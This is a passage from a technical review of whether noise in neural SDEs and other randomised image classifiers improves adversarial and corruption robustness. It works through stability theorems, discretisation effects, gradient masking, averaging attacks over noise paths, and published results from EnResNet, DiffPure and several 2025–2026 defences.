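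A nonlinear drift can damp small perturbations while keeping the classes apart, which is what a classifier needs. An example is f(h) = h − h³ in one dimension. Without noise, positive states settle at 1 and negative ones at −1, so the final layer can read the class off the sign. Two positive states near 1 approach each other at a rate of 2, so small perturbations there shrink. One might hope that multiplicative noise would speed up the damping.

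It slows it down. For a positive state, Itô's formula gives

$$d\log h = \left(1 - h^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)dt + \sigma\,dB$$

If σ² is below 2, log h settles into a steady fluctuation with no long-run trend, so h² must average 1 − σ²/2. The gap between two nearby positive states has the growth rate 1 − 3h² − σ²/2, averaged over the path, and inserting the average of h² gives −2 + σ². With σ = 1 the damping rate falls from 2 to 1, because the noise pushes the state towards zero, where the drift contracts less. If σ² is above 2, all states go to zero and the two classes merge. (The cubic term breaks the corollary's Lipschitz assumption, but flattening it at very large h would hardly change the result.)

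This is one example, and a trained network might behave differently. Noise moves the hidden state, and in some networks the drift at its new position may damp an attack more than it damps the difference between classes. But that would depend on the trained drift, and the theorem assumes nothing about the drift except its Lipschitz constant.

Additive noise leads to a similar problem for a different reason. It cancels from the perturbation equation, so the corollary's method gives only the noise-free rate L. Oh and colleagues avoid this by comparing distributions of hidden states, without requiring the two images to share a noise path. If the drift pulls distant states back towards the origin, a known result on Langevin equations (roughly, drift plus additive noise) shows that the two distributions converge exponentially. Under their conditions, both converge to the same invariant distribution,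 whatever the input. Oh and colleagues suggest that this may suitably describe what happens in deep layers. But if a classifier receives the image only through its initial state, this convergence means that the hidden state gradually loses information about the image.

Yet depth improved accuracy in their experiments. On BasicMotions, a small dataset of movement recordings in four classes, their network with multiplicative noise scored 45% at depth 10, 93% at depth 50 and 100% at depth 100 when half the values were missing. They took this as support for the theory. But their networks also receive the data series through the drift at every depth, and each BasicMotions series has 100 time points, so the network at depth 10 had probably read only a tenth of the recording. Across 30 datasets, this type of network averaged 71.7% accuracy with the series in the drift and 51.7% without it.

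Feeding in the data continuously is a way to avoid forgetting the input, but the stability theorem then no longer applies in its original form. The drifts for the clean and the perturbed series differ even when their hidden states are equal, so, as in a recurrent network, hidden states that are equal do not stay equal.

### Finite depth and finite steps

The theorem gives the growth rate in the limit of infinite depth, but a network stops at a finite depth T. At that depth the random term σB_T remains, and it is large compared with the decay when σ² is only slightly above the threshold. At σ = 1.5 the toy equation is almost surely stable, but 47% of paths have amplified the error after one unit of depth. At σ = 2.8 the share is 15% at depth 1 and still about 2% at depth 4. The theorem guarantees that each path eventually starts to decay for good, but the depth at which this happens varies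 between paths and has no upper limit.

The network also takes finite steps. Higham, Mao and Yuan show in *Almost Sure and Moment Exponential Stability in the Numerical Simulation* that the Euler–Maruyama method preserves the stability of scalar linear equations if the steps are small enough. They also give a nonlinear equation that is almost surely exponentially stable but whose Euler–Maruyama approximation does not reproduce this stability at any step size.

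How small the steps have to be depends on the noise. In the toy equation, each Euler–Maruyama step multiplies the error by 1 + Δt + σ√Δt z, and the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the size of this factor, divided by Δt. At σ = 2.8 it comes to:

| Step size | Growth rate per unit of depth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | −1.49 |
| 0.05 | −3.37 |
| exact equation | −2.92 |

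With four steps per unit of depth, the error grows in the simulation even though it shrinks rapidly in the exact solution. The step size matters less when the noise is weaker, but the classifier is the discretised network, so anyone applying the theorem has to check the solver as well as the equation.

### More than one source of noise

The experiments probably did not use the single shared Brownian motion that the corollary assumes. Liu and colleagues define multiplicative noise through a diagonal matrix, which gives every coordinate its own Brownian motion, though they describe the diffusion in their experimental settings only as proportional to h. Noise injection in ordinary networks also normally draws a separate random number for each unit.

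With n independent sources, G multiplies coordinate i by σ dB_i. Using V = ‖ε‖² as before, the average growth of V is still at most (2L + σ²)V. The noise requirement in the third condition changes, however, because

$$\lVert\nabla V^{\top}G_\Delta\rVert^2 = 4\sigma^2\sum_i \varepsilon_i^4 \ge \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}V^2$$

The worst case is a perturbation spread evenly over all coordinates, for which the separate kicks mostly cancel in V. Putting c₃ = 4σ²/n into the theorem gives

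$$\lambda \le L + \sigma^2\left(\frac12 - \frac1n\right)$$

With one coordinate, this bound is the corollary's L − σ²/2. With two, it does not depend on the noise. With three or more, it rises with the noise, and for the thousands of coordinates in an image classifier it is practically L + σ²/2. So for image classifiers, the proof used to explain why noise helps gives a guarantee that weakens as noise increases.

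The upper bound can rise without the perturbation growing faster. If the drift is f(h) = h and each coordinate has its own noise, the coordinates evolve as n separate toy equations. When σ² is above 2, each coordinate decays along almost every path, and so does the whole vector. A different Lyapunov function might capture this decay. The choice V = ‖ε‖² fails because its bound must hold for an evenly spread perturbation at every moment, while in the long run a single coordinate usually dominates.

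The decay can take a very long depth to appear, though. One example has 10,000 coordinates, f(h) = h, and an initial perturbation spread evenly over them, which is roughly what an ℓ∞ attack tends to produce. On every path, some coordinates are multiplied by unusually large factors, and the vector's length depends mainly on those coordinates. With independent noise at σ = 0.5, the length after one unit of depth is close to 3.08 times its initial value on nearly every path. Without noise the factor would be 2.72, and with one shared source its median would be 2.40. Independent noise therefore makes the typical perturbation larger here, and the root mean square from the first table is now the normal outcome instead of a rare one. With σ = 2, well above the threshold for almost sure decay, the median length returns to its starting value only after about 50 units of depth.

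With average pooling after the SDE block, a perturbation spread evenly over many coordinates would be scaled by about the mean factor, 2.72, which is also the factor without noise. In this linear example, the final layer would therefore receive almost the same perturbation with or without noise.

The form of the diffusion matters as much as the number of sources. In two dimensions, let J be the matrix that turns a vector by 90 degrees, and suppose that the drift is f(h) = Jh, so that a noise-free network merely rotates its hidden state and keeps all distances constant. With dropout-type noise from a single Brownian motion, the difference between two states obeys

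$$d\varepsilon = J\varepsilon\,dt + \sigma J\varepsilon\,dB, \qquad d\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \sigma^2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2\,dt$$

Each noise increment is at right angles to the difference ε, so it always lengthens ε slightly. As a result, ε grows by a factor of e^(σ²t/2) on every path. At a keep probability of 0.8, where σ is 0.5, it grows by 13% per unit of depth.

Dropout-type noise performed best in the attack experiment of Liu and colleagues, but in the pure-rotation example it amplifies every perturbation, while a noise-free network would keep each perturbation the same size. Nobody would expect a trained image classifier to be a pure rotation, but the example shows that whether noise stabilises a network depends on how the diffusion and the trained drift interact. An explanation of the measured robustness would therefore have to examine both in the attacked network.

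## How much robust accuracy remains when the attack averages over noise paths

The most complete measurements come from EnResNet, the noisy ResNet that Wang and colleagues based on the smoothing account. They averaged each attack gradient over five noisy passes to avoid gradient masking, while Liu and colleagues report no gradient averaging for their neural SDEs.

### EnResNet on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained these networks adversarially for 200 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 5,000 to choose which version to test. Their main attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. It starts from the clean image and uses no random restarts.

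| Network | Noise | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | no | 0.27 | 75.11% | 46.03% |
| ResNet20 | yes | 0.27 | 77.21% | 49.06% |
| Two ResNet20s | no | 0.54 | 75.75% | 47.28% |
| Two ResNet20s | yes | 0.54 | 80.34% | 50.06% |
| ResNet44 | no | 0.66 | 78.89% | 48.85% |
| ResNet44 | yes | 0.66 | 82.03% | 51.83% |
| Wide ResNet (WRN-14-2) | no | 0.69 | 78.37% | 48.85% |
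| ResNet20 plus ResNet44 | no | 0.93 | 77.92% | 51.47% |
| Five ResNet20s | yes | 1.35 | 82.52% | 51.48% |
| ResNet110 | no | about 1.7 | 82.19% | 52.02% |
| Two ResNet110s | yes | about 3.5 | 82.43% | 53.03% |

(The parameter counts for ensembles are sums, and the count for ResNet110 is an extrapolation from the two smaller ResNets.)

Adding noise to a single ResNet20 or ResNet44 raises its robust accuracy by 3.0 points without adding parameters. Moving from ResNet20 to ResNet44 without noise raises robust accuracy by 2.8 points but requires 2.4 times as many parameters.

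The largest gain for ResNet20, from 46.03% to 51.48%, comes from comparing one plain network with five noisy ones. About 3.0 of the 5.5 points come from the noise and 2.4 from the four extra copies. Those copies are a poor use of parameters, since a single noisy ResNet44 does slightly better with half the parameters of all five. A plain ResNet110 also does slightly better than the five copies, with somewhat more parameters.

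Wang and colleagues argue that ensembles without noise "cannot boost natural and robust accuracy much", because pairing two plain ResNet20s adds only 1.3 points under attack when they are trained jointly and 1.8 when they are trained separately. But an ensemble of their plain ResNet20 and ResNet44 matches the five noisy ResNet20s under the main attack, with about two-thirds of the parameters. The noisy ensemble is more accurate on clean images, at 82.52% against 77.92%.

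Some of the gain under attack reflects better accuracy on clean images. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy adjusts for images that the network already got wrong without an attack. By this measure, noise makes correct answers only slightly harder to overturn. It raises the ratio from 61.3% to 63.5% for ResNet20 and from 61.9% to 63.2% for ResNet44, while a plain ResNet110 reaches 63.3%.

The largest single network in the study, WideResNet34-10 with noise, reached 56.60%. Wang and colleagues did not report a result for the same network trained the same way without noise. Instead, they compare their result with the 56.61% published for TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. The two results are nearly equal, but the methods differ in both noise and training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Combining this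 network with two noisy ResNet110s gave 57.94%, the best result in the study.

With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points, or less if the two networks tend to fail on the same images. The 3.0-point gain from noise is therefore more than four standard errors. The half-point gap between the five noisy ResNet20s and the plain ResNet110 could easily be due to chance. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which Wang and colleagues do not report. It is reassuring, though, that two network sizes gave nearly the same gain.

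On CIFAR-100, a pair of noisy ResNet20s kept 26.25% accuracy under the same attack, and a plain ResNet44 with slightly more parameters kept 25.81%. This difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6 points, although Wang and colleagues call the noisy pair much more robust.

### What five paths leave open

Sampling error is a smaller worry than the strength of the attack. If the noise weakens the attack even a little, masking could explain the whole gain. The noisy ResNet20's accuracy drops from 77.21% on clean images to 49.06% under attack. Suppose accuracy falls linearly as the effective perturbation grows, and averaging over five paths gave the attack only 90% of its possible effect. A full-strength attack would then leave 45.9%, about the same as the plain network's 46.03%.

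In the simple attack model used earlier, where the loss is linear in the pixels, whether this happens depends mainly on the mean of a gradient coordinate divided by its standard deviation across noise paths.

| Mean in standard deviations | Effect achieved with five paths | Accuracy with exact gradients | Gain over plain ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 40.5% | −5.6 points |
| 0.35 | 90% | 46.1% | 0.0 points |
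| 0.5 | 96% | 47.7% | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 99.7% | 49.0% | 2.9 points |

Wang and colleagues do not report this ratio. They use fairly weak noise, a tenth of the activations' spread at each block, so the ratio could well be in the lower half of the table. Measuring it would take only a few hundred backward passes per image.

They did check separately for masking, by training EnResNets without adversarial examples and attacking them with the same 20 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% with one copy, 0.02% with two and 0.03% with five, and they conclude that masking does not play an important role. This does rule out severe masking, at least in those networks. But networks trained without adversarial examples usually fail at a small fraction of 8/255, so an attack half as strong would probably also have reduced accuracy to near zero. The check cannot detect the loss of a tenth of the attack's strength,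 which is the amount that matters for the adversarially trained networks.

Two weaker attacks in the same study give some evidence that masking does occur. They are the single-step FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The table lists the gain in accuracy under each attack, in percentage points.

| Change to the network | FGSM | 20-step attack | C&W |
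|---|---|---|---|
| From ResNet20 to ResNet44, no noise | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Noise added to ResNet20 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Noise added to ResNet44 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Noise helps much more against C&W than against the 20-step attack, while extra depth helps about equally against both. The ensembles follow the same pattern. The five noisy ResNet20s and the plain ResNet20–ResNet44 pair are equally accurate under the 20-step attack, but the noisy ensemble is six points ahead under C&W.

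The C&W attack's settings may explain why. Wang and colleagues ran 50 iterations of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0006. Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, so the attack can change a pixel value by only about 4/255. Noise makes successive gradients disagree, which shrinks Adam's steps and limits the change further. The researchers also set the confidence margin to zero, so the attack only needs to push an image just past the decision boundary, where a fresh noise path can easily restore the right answer. Part of the noisy networks' advantage under C&W is therefore probably an artefact of the attack. These problems affect the 20-step attack less because it takes full-size steps and keeps increasing the loss after the image is misclassified.

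Wang and colleagues also tested black-box transfer attacks. The five noisy ResNet20s kept 62.99% accuracy on adversarial images made with a plain ResNet20, compared with 51.48% under direct attack. The direct attack was stronger, as expected if the noise does not mask gradients.

In the other direction, the plain ResNet20 had 58.74% accuracy on images made with the noisy ensemble. Wang and colleagues count this in the noisy network's favor, but the two networks also differ in clean accuracy. The noisy ensemble kept 76.3% of its clean accuracy on the transferred images, and the plain network kept 78.2%. The plain network also kept a larger share with ResNet44, but the noisy ensemble did with ResNet110, so the noisy networks have no consistent advantage on transferred images after accounting for clean accuracy.

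Results from black-box attacks that repeatedly query the target are harder to interpret, because noise hides the small changes in score they rely on. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tests noise in the hidden features of VGG19 and ResNet50 classifiers on CIFAR-10. The attacks became more effective when the attacker averaged five or ten queries for each update, even with the total number of queries unchanged. The noisy networks still did better than the undefended ones. A noisy classifier can therefore keep high accuracy under a query attack even if its averaged version is little more robust than the network without noise, so a white-box attack with enough noise paths remains the more informative test.

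The number of paths an attack needs to average over varies widely between defences. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* reports no significant gain from averaging more than ten gradients against random defences on CIFAR-10. If EnResNet behaves similarly, an attack that averages over five paths may be only slightly weaker than one that uses more.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports very different results for a random defence based on filtered transformations. It compares PGD attacks that average over 5, 10 and 20 draws, with everything else held fixed. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at a perturbation limit of 1/255, and by about 19 points at limits from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws, so the attack may not have reached its full strength even at 20. A drop one sixth as large as the 19-point drop would eliminate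 EnResNet's three-point gain.

The attack on EnResNet also uses only one starting point and one loss, and its 20 steps are few by later standards for random defences. These limitations also apply to the plain networks in the comparison, so they affect the absolute figures more than the size of the gain. The number of noise paths affects only the noisy networks, so a re-evaluation should start with that number.

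### Separating the averaging from the randomness

EnResNet's gain could come from averaging over noise, which changes the classifier's decisions, or from the attacker not knowing the next noise path. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects in studies of other randomised defences.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues examined defences that randomly transform the image before classification in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They found that most have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. This helps the case for EnResNet in one respect, because noise does not automatically make an attack fail and five paths may be enough when the noise is mild, but it also means that the randomness itself provides very little protection.

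They also found a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A random classifier is useful only if it gives the same answer whatever the random draw, so its designers train it to be invariant to the randomness. The more invariant it becomes, the less the randomness can interfere with an attack. In slides on the work, Gao adds that random defences still make black-box attacks harder.

Fixing the random seed separates the two effects more directly. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this for three defences on CIFAR-10. The first was randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. With about five or more copies, the fixed and random versions had practically the same accuracy under PGD. The second defence adds noise to the image and then refines it with an energy-based model, a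 network that scores how plausible an image looks. Fixing the noise also did almost no harm to this defence.

Both results are evidence that any remaining robustness comes from averaging over the noise rather than from keeping it secret. Fixed noise should in theory make randomized smoothing easier to attack, since the attacker can optimise against it, but five copies were enough to remove any visible difference.

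The third defence, DiffPure, is the closest to a neural SDE. It adds noise to an image and then runs a learned SDE that gradually removes the noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation too. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure with the PGD method from the AutoAttack package, and varied the number of noise patterns that the defence cycled through.

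| Noise patterns | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One | 67% |
| Two, alternating | 83% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

Alternating among just three noise patterns gave the same result as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its deterministic denoising, because a single pattern retains about three-quarters of the accuracy.

The remaining 21 points are harder to interpret. An attacker who knows all three patterns could compute the exact average gradient by running each one, but Lucas and colleagues do not say that their attack did this. If the pattern instead changed at each step of the attack, some of the increase from 67% to 88% is masking. But an attacker can overfit a perturbation to a single pattern, so 67% probably understates the robustness of an average over many patterns. The averaged classifier's accuracy under this attack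 could plausibly lie anywhere between 67% and 88%.

The purification defence by Hill and colleagues similarly combines a learned drift with Gaussian noise, and they varied how long the process runs. With 100 steps or fewer, it gave almost no robustness, even though it added noise at every step. Robustness then increased gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. The amount of noise therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Over a long run, the learned drift moves the image back towards typical images, and the noise helps erase the attacker's perturbation.

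Hill and colleagues compare robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their purification defence kept 54.9% under the adaptive attack, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, 56.4% for TRADES and 62.5% for a later network by Carmon and colleagues. None of those three uses noise at test time. The strongest noisy EnResNet and the purification defence therefore fall within the range that adversarial training alone had reached by 2019, but below the top of it.

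Lucas and colleagues also propose a test that can be used when the noise is fixed. They choose a subspace of one to six dimensions around an image, search it on a grid for misclassified points, and check whether PGD also finds adversarial examples there. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found one for every image known to be vulnerable. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that earlier work had shown to mask its gradients, PGD found them for only 86% of the vulnerable images and the grid search for 95%. The same comparison could reveal gradient masking in an EnResNet with a fixed set of noise paths, because the grid search does not use gradients.

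### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Gaussian noise with small shifts of the image. The method shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, computes the network's features for each shifted copy, shifts the features back into alignment, and averages them. With shifts of up to three pixels, this takes 49 forward passes. The method is named after stochastic resonance, a technique in which added disturbances help to recover a signal that a coarse measurement would miss.

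The set of shifts is fixed and known, so an attacker can use the exact gradient of the average. Lao and colleagues tested both an attacker who ignores the defence and one who uses every forward pass. The results below are for an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker ignores it | Defence, attacker uses every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22% | 56.08% | 53.58% |
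| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| C&W | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

About two-thirds of the gain remains when the attack accounts for the defence. The gradient is deterministic, so random variation in it cannot explain the 5.4 points that remain under 20-step PGD. The experiment is therefore better evidence than EnResNet's that averaging over several versions of an input can improve robustness, although it averages over shifted images rather than noise inside the network.

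Lao and colleagues call the attack that uses every pass the worst case, but AutoAttack brought accuracy lower, to 49.78%, without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence could reuse the images AutoAttack produced. A version of AutoAttack that used every pass would presumably lower accuracy further, and without that test the size of the gain is uncertain. Lao and colleagues also regard the time and memory the full attack needs as an advantage for the defender. It takes eight times as long with 100-step PGD and needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.35 for one ImageNet-sized image, but an ordinary data-centre graphics card can handle that.

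Their theory also shows how much an attacker can limit the benefit of averaging. If the feature changes caused by the perturbation were uncorrelated across 49 shifts, averaging would reduce their typical size to 1/√49, or 14% of the original. Lao and colleagues measured the correlation in a vision transformer on ImageNet while the attack used all the shifts, and found average values between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. For N changes of equal size with correlation c, the average has a relative size of

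$$\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}}$$

With N = 49 this is between 33% and 65%. More shifts would help only slightly, because the formula cannot fall below √c. The same applies to noise paths, because averaging removes only the part of a perturbation's effect that differs between paths. An attacker who averages gradients targets the part the paths share.

In the most recent of these studies, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) again put noise inside the network, inspired by the variable responses of neurons in the brain. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, measured how attacks changed the activations of its second convolutional layer, and added Gaussian noise with the same correlations. They then froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones on clean images with the noise switched on.

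The comparison covered three kinds of noise with the same total variance: the structured noise, uncorrelated noise that varies in size between units, and independent noise of equal size in every unit. The table gives accuracy at an attack strength of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, five times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Structured noise | Uncorrelated noise, size varies | Uncorrelated noise, equal size | No noise |
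|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD (PGD with adaptive steps) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square (black-box search) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

PGD is stronger than the single-step attack, and the white-box attacks are stronger than the black-box one, so two common signs of gradient masking are absent. But Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws, and their noise is strong. Its variance is 2 per unit, a standard deviation of 1.41, in a network whose tanh units produce values between −1 and 1. If the noise enters after the tanh, its standard deviation exceeds the largest value a unit can produce, and the gradient from a single draw could be a poor estimate of the average. The 35% accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack might lower it considerably.

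The advantage of structured noise over equal, independent noise is also hard to interpret. The structured noise is largest in the directions that attacks use, so it may train the later layers to ignore those directions, as Preble and colleagues intended. But it would also make the gradient most random in those directions. Repeating the attack with, say, 100 draws per step would help separate the two effects, because averaging over more draws should reduce only the effect of the gradient randomness.

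Accuracy under the Square attack rises from 6% without noise to 59% with even the simplest noise, as expected if noise interferes with the search. Square keeps a random change to the image when it increases the loss, and strong noise makes the comparison of losses before and after the change unreliable.

Even under PGD without gradient averaging, networks with structured noise kept 57% accuracy at an attack strength of 0.1, while adversarially trained networks kept 74%. Averaging over the noise could only widen this gap, because the adversarially trained networks have no noise to average over.

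## Whether the benefit comes from noise in training or noise at test time

A neural SDE normally has noise during both training and testing, so a gain in robust accuracy can come from either. Training noise changes the learned weights, while test noise randomises the output, and only test noise can interfere with an attacker's gradient. If the gain comes from the weights, a user can switch the noise off at test time and classify with a single pass, and an evaluator can attack the resulting deterministic network with exact gradients.

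### What training with noise penalises

Let v(h, t) be the loss that a state h at depth t would end up with if the noise were off from then on. Along a noise-free trajectory this loss is constant, like the eventual score in the smoothing account, so the first-order terms of Itô's formula cancel. Averaging over noise paths leaves the second-order term:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = L_0 + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{\top} H\, G\big)\,dt$$

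L₀ is the loss without noise, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of v with respect to the hidden state. If the noise is small, one can evaluate the integral along the noise-free trajectory.

The two-class case makes the extra term easier to read. Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over the other, and p the probability that the network gives the correct class. With cross-entropy loss and additive noise of size σ, the integrand is

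$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2 - (1-p)\,\Delta m\Big]$$

The first part is a penalty on the squared slope of the score. The second depends on curvature and can have either sign, but it is zero wherever the score is linear in the hidden state. So training on noisy passes is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on sensitivity. For example, an image with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. With σ = 0.2 and one unit of depth, a slope of 3 adds about 0.016 to that loss, and a slope of 10 adds about 0.18.

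The idea that noise in training acts like a penalty on slope goes back at least to Bishop's 1995 paper *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, which Liu and colleagues cite. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* derives an approximate penalty of this kind for recurrent networks with small noise, and finds that it favours larger classification margins and more stable dynamics.

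The penalty is a limited defence, partly because it weakens as the network becomes confident. The factor p(1−p) falls from 0.25 for an undecided image to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, which makes the penalty on a given slope about 25 times weaker. The penalty also covers only the region around the training images that the noise reaches, and it applies to the hidden state, whereas an attacker changes pixels. With additive noise, training can also weaken the penalty by enlarging the activations, which Wang and colleagues prevented by scaling their noise.

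The method in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022) is designed to let the network reduce the effect of the noise during training. The paper reports that starting with strong noise gave a greater improvement on corrupted inputs, although a second-order expansion is inaccurate for noise that strong.

### Clean and corrupted images

Liu and colleagues tested their noise-trained networks on clean images, both with the noise off and by averaging over several noisy passes. They did the same for the dropout-type network on CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C, whose images have defects such as motion blur, fog and Gaussian noise at five levels of severity. None of the networks saw corrupted images in training. The table gives the accuracies for dropout-type noise.

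| Test images | Neural ODE | Noise in training only | Noise in training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.63% | 83.60% | 84.55% |
| STL-10 | 58.03% | 61.26% | 62.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.19% | 47.04% | 47.81% |
| CIFAR-10-C, mildest | 75.89% | 77.02% | 79.07% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severest | 53.02% | 53.81% | 55.99% |
| TinyImageNet-C, mildest | 23.01% | 22.85% | 23.84% |
| TinyImageNet-C, severest | 9.88% | 9.09% | 9.44% |

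On clean images, most of the gain comes from training. It accounts for two-thirds of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and nearly four-fifths on STL-10. Damping is not needed to explain this part. Additive noise, which cancels out of the perturbation equation, gave 83.65% on CIFAR-10 with the noise off, slightly more than either of the other two types. (On Tiny-ImageNet it gave almost nothing.)

The proportions reverse on CIFAR-10-C, where training noise adds 0.8 points at the most severe corruption level and test noise adds another 2.2. Corrupted images probably lie closer to the decision boundaries, where averaging several predictions corrects more mistakes.

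But the total gain of 3.0 points is nearly the same as the 2.9-point gain on clean images. The noisy network is a better classifier overall, but if the same networks produced both sets of results, it loses as much accuracy as the neural ODE between clean CIFAR-10 and the severest corruption (28.6 points). The noise-off network loses 29.8 points.

The TinyImageNet-C results are weaker still. Without test noise, the noise-trained network scores lower than the neural ODE at every severity level, although it scores 1.9 points higher on clean images. With test noise, it scores higher than the neural ODE at the three mildest levels, by at most 0.8 points, but still lower at the two most severe. Liu and colleagues report an improvement in eight of ten cases across the two datasets, which is true of the version with test noise. They do not report how much the results vary between training runs, so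 some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### When data augmentation replaces the noise

Oganesyan and colleagues trained each network five times, with and without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), and reported the spread of the results. The table gives mean accuracies. Their noise is additive with a constant σ, so the stability theorem cannot explain any benefit they found.

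| Dataset | Augmentation | Neural ODE | Neural SDE, noise off | Neural SDE, 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 90.9% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 62.5% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 74.7% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | no | 36.8% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | yes | 50.1% | 37.4% | 50.3% |

Without augmentation, noise helps on all three datasets, and at least three-quarters of the gain remains when the noise is turned off at test time. A single noisy pass does slightly worse than the network with noise off (86.0% against 86.7% on CIFAR-10), so noise at test time lowers accuracy unless the user averages several passes. With augmentation, the neural SDE has almost no advantage over the neural ODE. Augmentation also helps much more than noise does. A neural ODE with augmentation scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10, compared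 with 87.0% for a neural SDE without it.

In describing their experiments, Liu and colleagues do not say whether they trained the networks on augmented images, which makes their results on clean images harder to interpret. If they trained without augmentation, adding it might have given the neural ODE the same improvement that noise did.

The exception is augmented Tiny ImageNet, where switching the noise off at test time lowers accuracy by 12.9 points. Oganesyan and colleagues attribute the drop to the bias of the noise-free pass, and their other results support this explanation. A single noisy pass already scores 49.4%, so the higher accuracy with noise does not come from averaging over paths. Accuracy with the noise off also varies more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the average over 20 paths.

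The amount of noise does not predict this failure. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, σ was 0.79 and switching the noise off lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. On augmented Tiny ImageNet, σ was only 0.3. The curvature of the class score also matters. When a class score replaces the loss in the second-order formula, the extra term is the gap between the averaged classifier and the noise-off network, and this gap depends on both the score's curvature and σ.

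More fundamentally, when the noise is off, the later layers may receive a state unlike any they received in training. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise in every coordinate almost always moves the state far from where it would have been without noise.

Oganesyan and colleagues ran no adversarial attack, so their results do not show that noise is useless against one. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, so a method can improve robustness without improving clean accuracy. Oganesyan and colleagues also chose σ by accuracy on held-out clean images, which led to less noise when they used augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the variance with augmentation was about one-sixteenth of the variance without it. Someone defending against attacks might have kept more noise and accepted lower accuracy on clean images.

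The study establishes only that the improvement on clean images is mostly a training effect, and that ordinary augmentation can replace it. Better clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that noise gives a neural SDE a special kind of stability.

### Noise-trained networks on other corrupted data

In a more recent study, *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate*, Gagliani, Pacifico and colleagues (2025) claim that all the benefit remains when the noise is turned off at test time. They trained a noisy dynamical system on clean handwritten digits. Each pixel sets the starting value of one unit, and the system then drifts towards one of its planted resting states, one for each digit. They tried independent noise of a fixed size, and also noise whose size and correlations were learned in training.

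| Test images | No noise in training | Fixed noise, size 0.1 | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.58% | 98.68% | 99.08% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 28.01% | 50.40% | 80.02% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.8 | 16.30% | 30.70% | 51.00% |
| Impulse noise | 60.38% | 80.62% | 94.41% |
| Fog | 24.47% | 30.52% | 54.24% |
| Motion blur | 82.77% | 82.22% | 84.84% |

These gains are far larger than those on CIFAR-10-C, though the dataset is much easier. Fixed noise helps a great deal against corruptions that resemble it but does not help against motion blur.

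The system assigns a digit by averaging its state late in the run and finding the nearest resting state. Gagliani and colleagues argue that this average is the same as the noise-free trajectory, so each noise-trained model performs exactly as well when run without noise using the same weights. They do not give separate figures for these deterministic runs. Exact agreement is probably too strong a claim, because the average of a nonlinear system differs from its noise-free path by a second-order term, and a large enough random fluctuation can push the state towards the wrong digit. For the small noise they used, approximate agreement is plausible, in which case the robustness would come from the trained weights rather than from noise at test time.

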